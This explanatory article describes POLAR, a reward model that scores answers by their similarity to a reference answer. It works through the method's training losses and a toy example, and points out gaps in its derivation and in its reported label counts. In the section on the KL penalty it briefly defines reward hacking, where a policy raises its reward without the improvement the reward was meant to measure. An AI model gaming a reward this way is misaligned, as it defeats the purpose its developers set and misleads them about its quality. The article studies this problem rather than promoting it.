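# Reward models that score similarity to a reference policy: POLAR and its alternatives

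## Absolute scores, reference answers and target policies

A reward model gives a numerical score to a language model's answer. Developers use it in reinforcement learning, where a language model produces answers and is trained to make the high-scoring ones more likely. Most reward models compute the score from the prompt and the answer alone. POLAR (Policy Discriminative Learning), a family of reward models from 2025, also needs a reference answer supplied with the prompt, and scores a new answer by how close it is to the reference.

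### One step of reinforcement learning

A language model can give many different answers to the same prompt, because it writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time and samples each from a probability distribution. The probability of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A language model viewed as a probability distribution over answers to each prompt is called a policy.

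Suppose the prompt asks how many r's there are in "strawberry", and the training program samples eight answers from the policy. Five answers are "two" and three are "three". A grader assigns 1 to each right answer and 0 to each wrong one. The program then adjusts the policy's weights slightly to make "three" more probable and "two" less, and moves on to the next prompt. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a guide for developers, describes this cycle of sampling, grading and updating, and warns that it cannot help a model that never succeeds at the task. If all eight answers were wrong, the program would have no right answer to make more probable.

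The score is the only information about an answer's quality that the update uses, so training will tend to reproduce the grader's errors.

### Scores learned from comparisons

A few lines of code can grade a count of the letters in a word, but nobody can write such code for a condolence note, so developers usually fit the score for tasks like that to people's judgments. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind the InstructGPT models, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. Each ranking breaks up into pairs, 6 for four answers and 36 for nine. The researchers then took a language model, removed the layer that outputs words, and trained the rest to output a single number for a prompt and an answer.

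The link between the pairs and the number is the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and the left-hand side is the predicted probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance of being preferred, since $1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$, and a gap of 2 gives it an 88% chance.

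Training minimises the Bradley-Terry loss, $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$, where $y_c$ is the answer that the person chose and $y_r$ the one they rejected. A pair that the model ranks correctly by a gap of 1 has a loss of 0.31, while a pair that it misranks by the same gap has a loss of 1.31, so misranked pairs change its weights the most. The usual test of the finished model is its preference accuracy, the share of pairs in which it gives the higher score to the answer that people preferred.

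The formula depends only on the difference between two scores. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the method, points out, adding the same constant to every score therefore leaves every prediction unchanged. For language models, the constant can even differ from prompt to prompt, because both answers in a pair always respond to the same prompt. Adding 100 to all the scores for one prompt and subtracting 7 from all the scores for another would change no prediction.

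*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) defines two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, $f(x)$. Equivalent reward functions predict the same preferences and lead to the same best policy under the training objective described below. A score of 4 for a poem and 1 for a proof is therefore no evidence that the poem is better than the proof. Because the zero point is arbitrary, the InstructGPT team had to choose one, and it shifted the scores so that answers written by its contractors averaged 0.

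*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which presents POLAR, contrasts the method with reward models that rely on "absolute preferences". An absolute score is one that a reward model computes without a reference. Unlike a temperature, it has no fixed scale.

### The penalty, and two things called "reference policy"

A learned score is an estimate, and reinforcement learning finds the answers for which the estimate is high, including those for which it is too high. Reward hacking is the name for a rise in the reward without the improvement that its designers wanted it to measure. The standard precaution is to subtract a penalty:

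$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's answers. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and the initial policy $\pi_{\text{init}}$, the model before reinforcement learning. It equals the average of $\log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{init}}(y \mid x))$ over the policy's answers. If the policy hasn't changed, the penalty is zero. An answer that training has made ten times as probable contributes $\log 10 \approx 2.3$, multiplied by $\beta$. Moving away from the initial policy therefore improves the objective only when the extra reward exceeds the added penalty.

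How far the policy moves depends on $\beta$. The exact solution to the objective multiplies the initial probability of each answer by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Rafailov and colleagues use this solution as the starting point of their own method. If two answers were equally likely at the start and one scores 1 point higher, the higher-scoring answer ends up 2.7 times as likely as the other with $\beta = 1$, and about 22,000 times as likely with $\beta = 0.1$. Adding the same constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt has no effect, because it multiplies their weights by the same factor, which the rescaling cancels.

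Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate. It also keeps the answers varied, since training without it could collapse the policy onto a single high-scoring answer.

They also call $\pi_{\text{init}}$ the "reference policy", and much of the field still does. *PoEM* (2026), which proposes a way to predict the result of reinforcement learning without running it, uses the phrase for the model that the penalty anchors the policy to. *Dynamic Important Example Mining for Reinforcement Finetuning* (2026) calls this model the "reference model" and notes that it is often the initial policy. POLAR's developers instead use "reference policy" for the policy that training should approach. Their conference slides, *Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025), describe a reward that measures the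 distance between "candidate and reference policies".

Training starts from the initial policy, and the penalty pulls the policy being trained back towards it. The other policy, called the target policy below, is where training is supposed to end up, and POLAR's reward pulls towards it. A single training run can include both the penalty and this reward.

To compute the penalty, the training program needs the initial policy's probability for each sampled answer, so it must have access to that model. POLAR needs only a reference answer, which counts as one sample from the target policy. The model or person that produced the answer doesn't have to be available. But a single answer can't show how much the target policy's answers would vary from one sample to the next.

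### Three ways to grade "strawberry"

The question about "strawberry" has a known answer, three, which makes it a good place to see how the kinds of reward differ.

A reward model that produces an absolute score receives only the question and the candidate answer. Whether its score tracks the correct count depends on the comparisons it was trained on. If the people who made them mostly favoured clear and confident prose, a well-laid-out answer that wrongly arrives at two may well outscore a curt but correct "3". To score such answers reliably, the reward model has to be able to produce the correct count itself, or at least distinguish a sound count from a faulty one.

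A rule doesn't need this knowledge, because its author has stored the correct value. OpenAI's *Graders* guide describes string checks that return 1 or 0. One checks whether the answer exactly matches the stored value, and a looser one checks whether the answer contains it. If the stored value is "3", the exact check rejects the correct answer "There are three r's", while the looser one accepts the wrong answer "There are 2 r's, at positions 3 and 8" because it contains a 3. A more careful rule would extract the final number and convert words to digits, which is usually good enough for arithmetic. But it would still give full marks to an answer that miscounts the letters along the way and then states the right total.

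In a comparison with a reference answer, the grader receives the question, the candidate and a complete model answer, such as "There are 3 'r's in the word 'strawberry'." It returns a number that should reflect how well the candidate agrees with the model answer. A measure of shared wording would favour a wrong answer that only changes the 3 to a 2 over a right answer that spells the word out letter by letter and concludes that there are three. A useful comparison therefore has to give the conclusion more weight than the phrasing. For questions without a single right conclusion, it is harder to say what the comparison should weigh. POLAR's own scores for answers of this kind are discussed later, along with the training on human rankings that shapes them.

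Reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) is a name for reinforcement learning in which a grader checks answers against a supplied reference answer, but sources use the term differently. *Towards Large Reasoning Models*, a survey from January 2025, presents RFT as a recent OpenAI proposal for adapting models to specialist fields and likens its grader to a reward model. OpenAI defines RFT by the grader, which customers can program to reward almost anything. It is now winding down the platform that offered RFT. *Dynamic Important Example Mining for Reinforcement Finetuning* applies the term to reinforcement learning on pairs of prompts and solutions in general. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), another survey, RFT means a different method, which samples answers once and trains only on the correct ones. POLAR's slides expand RFT as "Reference-based Fine-Tuning", which is closest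 to the meaning relevant here.

### The complaints behind POLAR

The same slides list the problems Dou and colleagues found with existing rewards. Reward models trained on preferences need large numbers of human labels, which have to cover every stage of the policy's training because the policy's answers change as it learns. The labels also conflict with one another, and the resulting scores generalise poorly. Rule-based rewards work well when answers can be verified, but they are hard to extend to other tasks.

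*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* independently supports the complaint about conflicting labels. It reports that contractors whom OpenAI had screened and instructed agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Reward models trained on the contractors' labels predicted those same contractors' choices with 72.4% accuracy.

The same experiment gives less support to the claim about generalisation. Accuracy on contractors whose labels the reward model had never seen was 69.6%, a drop of less than three points. But these were new people judging familiar kinds of prompt, so the result does not address Dou and colleagues' concerns about new tasks and about policies whose answers look unlike the labelled ones.

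Rules can't score every kind of task. One worked example in InternLM's public code repository, *POLAR*, asks for a short, witty one-sentence summary of the first *Dune* novel, and no string check can recognise wit. OpenAI recommends reinforcement fine-tuning for unambiguous tasks, on which experts working separately would reach the same answer.

A reference answer is an appealing way around these problems because it can accompany an open-ended prompt as easily as an arithmetic problem. It still requires some human judgment, since someone has to write the reference answer, or choose a model to write it, for every training prompt. Rafailov and colleagues observe that people's relative judgments are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, and a reference answer is a demonstration. Whether reference answers are worth using therefore depends on how easily good ones can be obtained,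 and on how much a reward model can learn about comparing answers before anyone labels anything.

POLAR is built on the assumption that the second point holds. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fudan University released it in July 2025, and the paper appeared later that year in the main track of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. The models have 1.8 billion and 7 billion parameters, and InternLM, the laboratory's language-model project, has published the code and weights under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Each size has a "base" version, trained only to tell policies apart by their answers, and a ready-to-use version trained further on human preferences.

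Both versions reward closeness to a reference, but they are trained differently, so what counts as close differs between them. What does closeness mean in each, and does whoever picks the reference answer also choose which preferences are rewarded?

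## How POLAR learns to tell policies apart

The base version of POLAR treats two answers as similar if the same policy probably produced both. It learns to do this from text sampled from language models, without human judgments. Each answer is labeled only with the model that produced it.

### One training example

The training program takes a document from a text corpus like those used to train language models and keeps a prefix of 1 to 1,024 tokens as the prompt. It then picks two different policies at random from a pool. The first policy continues the prompt twice, producing the reference answer and the positive, and the second continues it once, producing the negative. Given the reference, the reward model should score the positive above the negative.

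Suppose the prefix is the opening of a recipe. The first policy continues it with numbered steps both times, and the second continues it with a story about somebody's grandmother. One set of steps is the reference, so the reward model should score the other set higher than the story. If the storytelling policy had been drawn first, a story would be the reference, and the model should score another story higher than the steps. The training example contains no information about whether the steps work or the story is good.

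Dou and colleagues filled the pool with 184 policies. Of these, 53 are base models, which have only learned to continue text, and 53 are chat models, which have also learned to follow instructions. The other 78 are checkpoints, copies of a single base model (InternLM3-8B) saved at different points in its training. Most of the models belong to seven open-weight families, including Llama, Qwen and Gemma, and they range from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The base models and checkpoints produced 3.56 trillion of the 3.60 trillion tokens of training text by continuing web pages. The chat models produced the rest, about 1%, by answering a small set of instructions.

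The sampling settings also matter. Each policy wrote at temperature 1.0, which leaves its probabilities unchanged, and chose each token from the 50 most likely, narrowed to the most likely of those that together hold 90% of the probability. Dou and colleagues report that a low temperature gave too little contrast between policies, and that a high one introduced biases that blurred what was typical of each. Some policies also repeated the same passage over and over. The team shortened these loops but kept enough repetition to show that the policy was prone to it, because this tendency helps identify which policy wrote a text.

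The reward model takes as input a single sequence made up of the prompt, the reference answer, a separator, the prompt again, the candidate answer and a closing marker. A linear layer turns the model's internal state at the closing marker into a single number, the score. Swapping the reference and the candidate can change the score, whereas an ordinary distance between two points is the same in both directions.

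Write $r(p, a, b)$ for the score of candidate $b$ against reference $a$ on prompt $p$. If $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the two answers from the first policy and $B_1$ is the answer from the second, the loss on one example is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(p, A_1, A_2) - r(p, A_1, B_1)\big)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry loss from the previous section, except that the preferred candidate is the one from the same policy as the reference, rather than the one a person chose. A model that cannot tell the two candidates apart gives them equal scores, for a loss of $\ln 2$, about 0.69. The loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt and reference, so adding a constant to every score for that pair doesn't change it. Pretraining therefore doesn't make scores against different references comparable.

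Dou and colleagues started from InternLM2.5 models that had already been through ordinary language-model training, then trained them on these examples for one pass. Training the 7-billion-parameter version took 912 Nvidia H800 GPUs 175 hours, or about 160,000 GPU-hours. The 1.8-billion version used 0.94 trillion tokens and about 18,000 GPU-hours. The team also expects that sampling trillions of tokens from other models will make data preparation considerably more expensive than it is for an ordinary language model.

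### From the penalty to a discriminator

Dou and colleagues argue that a model that recognises the source of a text can be useful as a reward. Their derivation starts from the objective with the KL penalty. Some of its steps are exact, and others are closer to analogy.

The starting point is the exact solution of that objective, given in the previous section. Solving it for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

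where $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy and $Z(x)$ is the rescaling factor, which is the same for all answers to a prompt. The identity holds for the policy that is optimal under $r$, and only for that policy. It also works in reverse. Pick any target policy that can produce the same answers as the initial policy, and the formula supplies a reward for which that target is optimal. Choosing a target is then a way of choosing a reward.

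Suppose, for example, that every answer to a prompt is either short or long. The initial policy, B, answers short with probability 0.3 and long with probability 0.7. The target, A, answers short with probability 0.9 and long with probability 0.1. With $\beta = 1$, and leaving out the constant, the formula gives short answers a reward of $\ln(0.9/0.3) \approx 1.10$ and long ones $\ln(0.1/0.7) \approx -1.95$. Reweighting B by these rewards multiplies 0.3 by 3 and 0.7 by one seventh, which gives 0.9 and 0.1, so training under this reward with the same $\beta$ would end exactly at A.

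The derivation then averages the reward over the target's own answers. Apart from the constant, the result is $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \| \pi_{\text{init}})$, which is zero if the two policies are the same. Dou and colleagues use this to motivate replacing the reward with a distance between policies. But the distance in the expression is from the target to the initial policy, which both stay fixed throughout training, and it doesn't involve the policy being trained. The average reward also doesn't shrink to zero as the policy improves. In the toy case, it rises from −1.03 for B to 0.79 for A, and it would rise further if the target were more unlike B. The formula measures how characteristic an answer is of the target compared with the initial policy, which is related to closeness to the target but not the same.

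The next step is a larger jump. It replaces the log-ratio, which depends on the probability of an answer under two policies, with a score that depends on two sampled answers, one from the target policy and one from the policy in training. The argument motivates this design choice but doesn't prove that the score equals or approximates the log-ratio. In place of the target policy's probabilities, the reward model has only what it can infer from the reference answer. In place of the initial policy's, it has the policies that supplied negatives during pretraining, which may not resemble the model a developer later trains.

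The last equation in the argument sets a divergence between the two policies equal to the average score of the policy's answers against the target's:

$$D(\pi, \pi^*) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(\tau, \tau^* \mid x)\big]$$

Here $\tau$ is an answer from the policy in training and $\tau^*$ is one from the target policy. As written, the equation makes the score grow as the policies move apart, but Dou and colleagues then state that a smaller difference should earn a larger reward. A minus sign would correct the direction, but the average still would not be a divergence, because a divergence is zero for identical policies and the Bradley-Terry loss does not determine where zero falls on the score scale.

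These faults don't affect training, because the loss is well defined without the equation. But they mean we can't use the derivation to determine what POLAR's score measures. Instead, we have to find which scores minimize the loss.

### What the loss rewards at its optimum

The simplest case has a known answer. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, analyse a discriminator that learns to separate a teacher model's answers from a student's, a technique discussed later among rewards that train against the policy. Their Theorem 4.1 concerns one fixed target distribution $\tau$ and negatives drawn independently from another distribution $q$. The score that minimises the Bradley-Terry loss is

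$$r^*(x,y) = \log \frac{\tau(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

This is the log-ratio of the earlier derivation again, with the source of the negatives where the initial policy stood.

The proof compares how often two opposite pairings of the same answers, $i$ and $j$, occur in training. In the first, $i$ comes from the target and $j$ from the negatives, and in the second, they are swapped. In the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between two scores is the log-odds that one answer is preferred to the other, so the best difference between the scores of $i$ and $j$ is the logarithm of the ratio of the first pairing's frequency to the second's. Because the target and negative answers are drawn independently, a single set of scores can give the best difference for every pair.

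In the toy case, suppose A is the target, B supplies the negatives, and both policies always answer correctly. A short answer from A is paired with a long one from B with probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. A long answer from A is paired with a short one from B with probability 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. The first pairing is 21 times as common, so short answers score higher than long ones by $\ln 21$, about 3.04.

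POLAR's pretraining is harder because the reward model has to infer the target policy from one reference answer. Suppose the pool holds only policies A and B, each equally likely to be the target, and the reference is short. A writes short answers three times as often as B, so the reference came from A with probability 0.75. If A is the target, a short positive is paired with a long negative with probability 0.63, and a long positive with a short negative with probability 0.03. If B is the target, these two probabilities swap. Overall, the first pairing has probability 0.75 × 0.63 + 0.25 × 0.03 = 0.48, and the second has probability 0.75 × 0.03 + 0.25 × 0.63 = 0.18. The lead of short answers over long ones therefore falls to $\ln(0.48/0.18)$, about 0.98. With a long reference, the same calculation puts long answers ahead.

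| What the reward model knows | Probability that A is the target | Short positive, long negative | Long positive, short negative | Lead of short answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target is A | 1 | 0.63 | 0.03 | 3.04 |
| One short reference | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| One long reference | 0.125 | 0.105 | 0.555 | −1.67 |

Every answer is correct, so quality doesn't affect these numbers. The reference is evidence about its source, and a single answer is weak evidence. A produces a long answer one time in ten. If a developer who wants the policy to become like A draws one of these as the reference, they will reward long answers on that prompt. Using two short references instead of one would raise the lead from 0.98 to 1.85. Dou and colleagues likewise suggest that more than one reference per prompt could make the reward less variable, particularly for open-ended tasks.

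The theorem doesn't quite cover the lower two rows of the table. Once the target is uncertain, the positive and the negative are no longer independent, because both depend on which policy went first. Putting the averaged probabilities into the log-ratio would give the short reference a lead of 1.30 instead of the correct 0.98. The theorem also assumes that every answer is possible under both distributions. POLAR's sampling rule excludes unlikely tokens, so some answers are possible for one policy and impossible for another. For those answers the ideal gap is infinite, but a real network trained for a finite time will produce a large, finite gap.

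The toy case also shows a further problem with reading the average score as closeness to the target. If the references come from A, nine in ten are short, and short answers outscore long ones by an average of 0.9 × 0.98 − 0.1 × 1.67, or about 0.72. A policy that always answers short therefore has a higher average score than A, because a tenth of A's answers are long. If the average measured closeness to A, A itself would have the highest average.

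A reward model can learn to recognise the source of a text and still judge its quality badly, as Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) found with image captions in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*. They prove a version of the same density-ratio result and warn that if positives and negatives come from different sources, the reward will reflect every difference between them, including length and style. They then trained a small reward model to score people's captions above a language model's captions of the same images. It was right on only 36% of a benchmark's preference pairs, worse than guessing, and when choosing among several captions it consistently picked the ones with more hallucinated content. In that experiment people always supplied the positives, whereas each of POLAR's policies supplies positives in some examples and negatives in others, so POLAR's training doesn't consistently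 favour any one policy.

### What gives a model's writing away

If the score depends on which policy probably produced an answer, it measures similarity in whatever features reveal the policy, and there are many such features. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 11,000 texts from each of several models, using the same prompts, and trained a classifier on 10,000 from each to identify the source. On the held-out texts, it picked the right one of five chat systems (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3) 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. For four base models continuing web text, it reached 87.3%, compared with 25% for guessing.

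The team then altered the texts and trained new classifiers, to find out where the signal was.

| Text given to the classifier | Five chat systems (chance 20%) | Four base models (chance 25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% | 87.3% |
| Punctuation and other special characters removed | 95.1% | 75.4% |
| Special characters removed, words shuffled | 88.9% | 68.3% |
| Special characters removed, letters shuffled | 39.1% | 38.9% |
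| Only the formatting (headings, bold, lists) | 73.1% | 38.5% |
| Paraphrased by another model | 91.4% | 71.7% |
| Translated into Chinese by another model | 91.8% | 74.0% |
| Summarised by another model | 58.1% | 44.7% |

Shuffling the words of a text destroys its grammar and argument, but the classifier still identified the right chat system almost nine times in ten, so word choice carries much of the signal. Some of that signal comes from stock phrases. GPT-4o favoured "certainly" and "overall", and Claude "according to" and "based on". The first token of a chat answer was enough for an accuracy of about 50%. The signal also survived translation into another language, so the models must also differ in what they mention and in how much detail. When Sun and colleagues told four instruction-following models to keep to one paragraph of at most 100 words, accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 93.0%.

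The right-hand column is more relevant to POLAR, since about 99% of its pretraining text came from base models continuing prefixes. In that column, formatting is nearly useless for telling models apart, while punctuation and spacing matter more than they do for chat systems. The match is loose, though, because the classifier was trained on thousands of examples from each of a handful of models and could learn each model's patterns. POLAR has to compare two texts, which in use may come from policies that weren't in its training data. Dou and colleagues report no tests with shuffled or paraphrased text, so we can only infer which features POLAR relies on.

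One plausible cue for telling policies apart is word overlap with the reference. Sun and colleagues compared pairs of chat answers to the same prompt using ROUGE-1, which measures how many single words two texts share. Pairs from the same system averaged 0.66, and pairs from different systems averaged 0.50. A discriminator could therefore partly succeed by checking how closely the candidate resembles the reference, without any notion of a policy. Its measure of similarity between policies would then be closer to a measure of similarity between answers than the theory suggests.

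Related policies are harder to tell apart. Among four sizes of Qwen2.5, trained in much the same way, the classifier's accuracy dropped to 59.8%, where guessing would give 25%. Many of POLAR's 131 base policies are related. If the program draws evenly from them, about 35% of the pairs will be two checkpoints of the same InternLM model. Training on such pairs might teach the reward model very fine distinctions, or it might mostly add noise.

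Training on the same text also makes models harder to tell apart. When Sun and colleagues trained two different base models on the same set of ChatGPT dialogues, the accuracy of telling them apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where chance is 50%. When they trained two copies of one base model, each on answers from a different model, a classifier could tell the copies apart 98.9% of the time. The traits that distinguish a policy seem to depend heavily on whose text it was last trained on.

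Newer work mostly extends the finding. *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (2026) reports that Bisztray and colleagues attributed computer code to one of five models with 95.4% accuracy, so the signal isn't confined to prose. *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (2026) reviews work in which counts of short runs of characters, words and parts of speech distinguish models, even when the type of text changes. But *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026) notes that detection can get worse on text from generators the classifier has not seen, and that attribution does not always carry over from one language to another. A general-purpose reward model will have to handle both new generators and different languages.

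*Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that randomness in training can give models recognisable fingerprints even when they are trained on identical data. These differences are unintended and don't reflect preferences. But if POLAR's discriminator used them, it would lower its loss, and a reward built on it would push the policy towards them.

### What improves as the reward model grows

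Dou and colleagues also asked how the pretraining loss changes with scale. They trained five smaller reward models, with between 50 million and 1 billion parameters, on up to 54 billion tokens, and measured the loss on examples held back from training. The curve they fitted is

$$L = 0.9 \cdot N^{-0.0425}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters. Doubling the size multiplies the loss by $2^{-0.0425} \approx 0.97$, a cut of about 3%. A similar curve for computing power, $L = 2.4 \cdot C^{-0.0342}$, gives a cut of a little over 2% per doubling. Both curves fit well, with $R^2$ values of about 0.99.

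On the fitted curve, a model with 50 million parameters has a loss of 0.42, which means it gives the right candidate a probability of about 65% (as a geometric mean over examples). At 1 billion parameters, the loss is 0.37 and the probability is about 69%. Guessing would give 50%, so models of these sizes are far from solving the task. If the curve continued to 7 billion parameters, which is outside the range of the fit, the probability would be about 71%.

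Under the formula, the loss approaches zero as the reward model grows, but this trend can't continue forever because no reader can perfectly tell apart policies whose answers overlap. With only the short-or-long policies A and B in the pool, the lowest achievable loss is about 0.58, whatever the size of the reward model. Real answers contain far more clues than their length, so the minimum for POLAR's pool must be much lower, though its value is unknown.

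The paper's abstract describes the curves as a relationship between computation and "performance", which here means telling policies apart, not predicting what people prefer. The two could well improve together, if a larger model notices finer differences between texts and the later training on human rankings can use them. But Dou and colleagues give the preference accuracy of a model with pretraining alone at only one size, 1.8 billion parameters, so their results don't show how that accuracy changes with model size.

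### Is the training neutral between criteria?

Dou and colleagues call their pretraining "criterion-agnostic". They argue that a reward model trained on preferences presupposes some absolute standard, but that for any given standard there is often another that ranks the same answers in reverse. For example, one standard may favour brief answers over thorough ones, while another does the opposite. Nobody could train on every possible criterion, so pretraining should commit to none and leave the choice for later. In their conference slides, they go further and describe an objective that "decouples" optimisation from subjective preferences.

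The claim holds up well when the choice is between two ends of a single scale. In the toy case, changing the target from A to B replaces a lead of $\ln 21$ for short answers with an equal lead for long ones. If every policy is as likely to come first as second, the model favours no direction until it is given a reference. A reward model trained on preferences, by contrast, applies the same idea of a good answer to every prompt.

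But a measure of closeness must also weigh differences in length, tone, accuracy, layout and much else against one another. The loss sets these weights by how well each feature separates the policies in the pool. Suppose A is right 60% of the time and B 50%, whatever the length of the answer. With A as the known target, a correct answer leads a wrong one by $\ln 1.5$, about 0.41, while a short answer still leads a long one by 3.04. A short wrong answer therefore beats a long correct one by $\ln 14$, about 2.64. Reversing the target reverses both preferences, so the opposing criteria remain perfectly balanced, but the weight of length relative to accuracy, which comes entirely from the make-up of the pool, does not change.

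POLAR's developers chose the models in that pool for variety in their training data and responses. Nearly all came from a few open-weight families released since December 2023. Every answer in the pretraining data came from a language model, although a reference answer may later come from a person. The prompts matter as much as the choice of models. Continuing a web page reveals differences in vocabulary, subject matter and tendency to get stuck repeating text, but it gives a policy few chances to refuse a dangerous request, admit ignorance or keep to a required format. Because those chances were rare and about 1% of the tokens came from chat models, differences in these behaviors had little influence on the loss.

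The pool ranges from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, so it contains both weak and capable models, and the checkpoints add earlier and later stages of a single model's training. Coherence and factual accuracy are therefore also clues to which policy wrote an answer, and training can teach the reward model to detect them. It should then tend to favour strong answers when the reference comes from a capable model, and weak answers when the reference comes from a weak one.

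Li and colleagues provide further evidence that the choice of comparisons shapes a label-free reward. Their main method takes a caption from the web, changes one fact in it (a red fence becomes blue) and trains the reward model to prefer the original. Because the rest of the caption stays the same, the model can't use author or style to identify the original. They trained two reward models without human preference labels, using different subsets of these edits chosen by how easily CLIP, a model that matches images with text, could detect the change. The two models scored almost the same on one benchmark (59.7% and 60.3%), but differed more at judging hallucinations (72.0% and 78.4%).

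The text method most similar to POLAR's pretraining is a 2026 method by Fan and colleagues, which Li and colleagues describe. Like POLAR, it needs no labels and starts from web pages. The real continuation of a passage is the positive, and the continuations of other passages in the same training batch are the negatives. Once trained, the method gives an absolute score without needing a reference. By the density-ratio result, this score should favour text that is much more likely after this passage than after others, which largely means text that stays on topic. Li and colleagues point out that, in the image setting, such a score can rate an accurate and an inaccurate answer on the same topic equally. POLAR's positive and negative continue the same prefix, so staying on topic distinguishes them much less, and the tendencies of the policy that produced the reference matter more.

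## How human rankings change what closeness means

The base version of POLAR compares answers by their likely source, regardless of that source's quality. To make the ready-to-use version, Dou and colleagues trained it further on 150,000 prompts, each with three answers that people had ranked from best to worst. Most of the prompts came from UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, two public collections of preference pairs, and a small share came from users of online chat platforms. Company staff with relevant expertise ranked the answers by preference and by how well each followed the instructions.

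### The ranking loss

Call the best answer $y_1$, the second-best $y_2$ and the worst $y_3$. The best one serves as the reference, and the loss on one example is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(p, y_1, y_2) - r(p, y_1, y_3)\big)$$

This is the pretraining loss with the second-ranked answer in place of the one from the reference's own policy.

Suppose the prompt asks for a pancake recipe. The best answer gives numbered steps with quantities. The second-best is a chatty paragraph that would also produce pancakes, and the worst has the same numbered layout as the best but leaves out the flour. A model with pretraining alone might well score the paragraph below the incomplete list, because the list looks more like the work of the reference's author. The ranking loss trains the model to score the paragraph higher.

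This stage is tiny compared with pretraining. One pass over 150,000 examples in batches of 320 updates the weights about 470 times. For the 7-billion-parameter model, a round took about half an hour on 16 GPUs, or 8 GPU-hours, compared with about 160,000 GPU-hours for pretraining. Dou and colleagues tried several settings and kept one that avoided over-optimisation.

The paper gives two accounts of where the three answers came from. According to its method section, a single policy produced all three, but the appendix on training data describes a mixture of sources. Prompts from the public collections already had two answers, and the team added a third from GPT-4o, OpenAI o1, DeepSeek-R1 or DeepSeek-V3, chosen at random. For the users' prompts, the team drew all three answers from those models or from the pool used in pretraining.

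The difference matters for what the model can learn. If one policy wrote all three answers, recognising the source is no help in ordering them, and the model has to find something else that separates second from third. With mixed sources, it depends on who came where. Say an older model wrote both of a prompt's original answers and GPT-4o wrote the third:

- If GPT-4o's answer ranks first, it becomes the reference, and the two candidates share a source. Recognising it doesn't help.
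- If GPT-4o's answer ranks second, the reference and the worst answer share a source, so the ranking contradicts what the model learned in pretraining.
- If GPT-4o's answer ranks last, the reference and the second-best answer share a source, and the ranking agrees with pretraining.

HH-RLHF dates from 2022, before any of the four added models existed, so the added answer probably usually ranked first. Dou and colleagues don't report how often it did.

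The same appendix also pairs the answers differently from the equation. It calls the best and second-best answers the positive pair, and the second-best and worst the negative pair, which would mean scoring the worst answer against a different reference. The equation is more likely to be right, because each example in the data format InternLM publishes for this stage has one reference, one chosen answer and one rejected answer.

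### What the rankings add

Dou and colleagues measured the preference accuracy of the 1.8-billion-parameter model before and after training on human rankings. The test has the same form as that training. The top-ranked answer to a question is the reference, and the model should score the second-ranked answer above the third. Guessing would be right half the time. The model averaged 66.3% with pretraining alone and 74.0% after training on the rankings.

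Accuracy rose most in creative writing, from 64.5% to 85.5%, followed by science and technology questions, from 66.7% to 79.8%. It fell slightly on standard language-processing tasks and dropped from 92.3% to 69.2% on reasoning. Both reasoning percentages are consistent with a sample of 13 questions, so the drop may amount to only three answers.

Dou and colleagues conclude that the model with pretraining alone "fails to achieve meaningful performance". That seems too harsh for a model that is right two-thirds of the time without having seen any human labels. But the test helps it considerably, because the reference is always the top-ranked answer, and an answer that resembles it is more likely than not to be good. A general-purpose measure of text similarity from OpenAI reached almost the same average, 65.5%.

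Most of the final accuracy seems to come from the human rankings. An ordinary language model trained on them without POLAR's pretraining averaged 72.6%, only 1.4 points below the full method, though the gap was larger when the two reward models were used for reinforcement learning.

### How many labels POLAR saves

Dou and colleagues present POLAR's need for only 150,000 labelled examples as one of its advantages. They contrast it with baselines that need "tens of millions", and their comparison of resources lists about 15.1 million for WorldPM-72B, a reward model from the Qwen group, and about 40 million for Skywork-Reward-8B.

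According to another appendix of the same paper, Skywork-Reward-8B was trained on a collection of 80,000 preference pairs, one five-hundredth of the number in the comparison. The smaller figure is more credible because the appendix names and describes the collection. If it is correct, Skywork-Reward-8B used about half as many labelled examples as POLAR. Each of POLAR's examples also took more work to label, because the staff had to rank three answers rather than choose between two.

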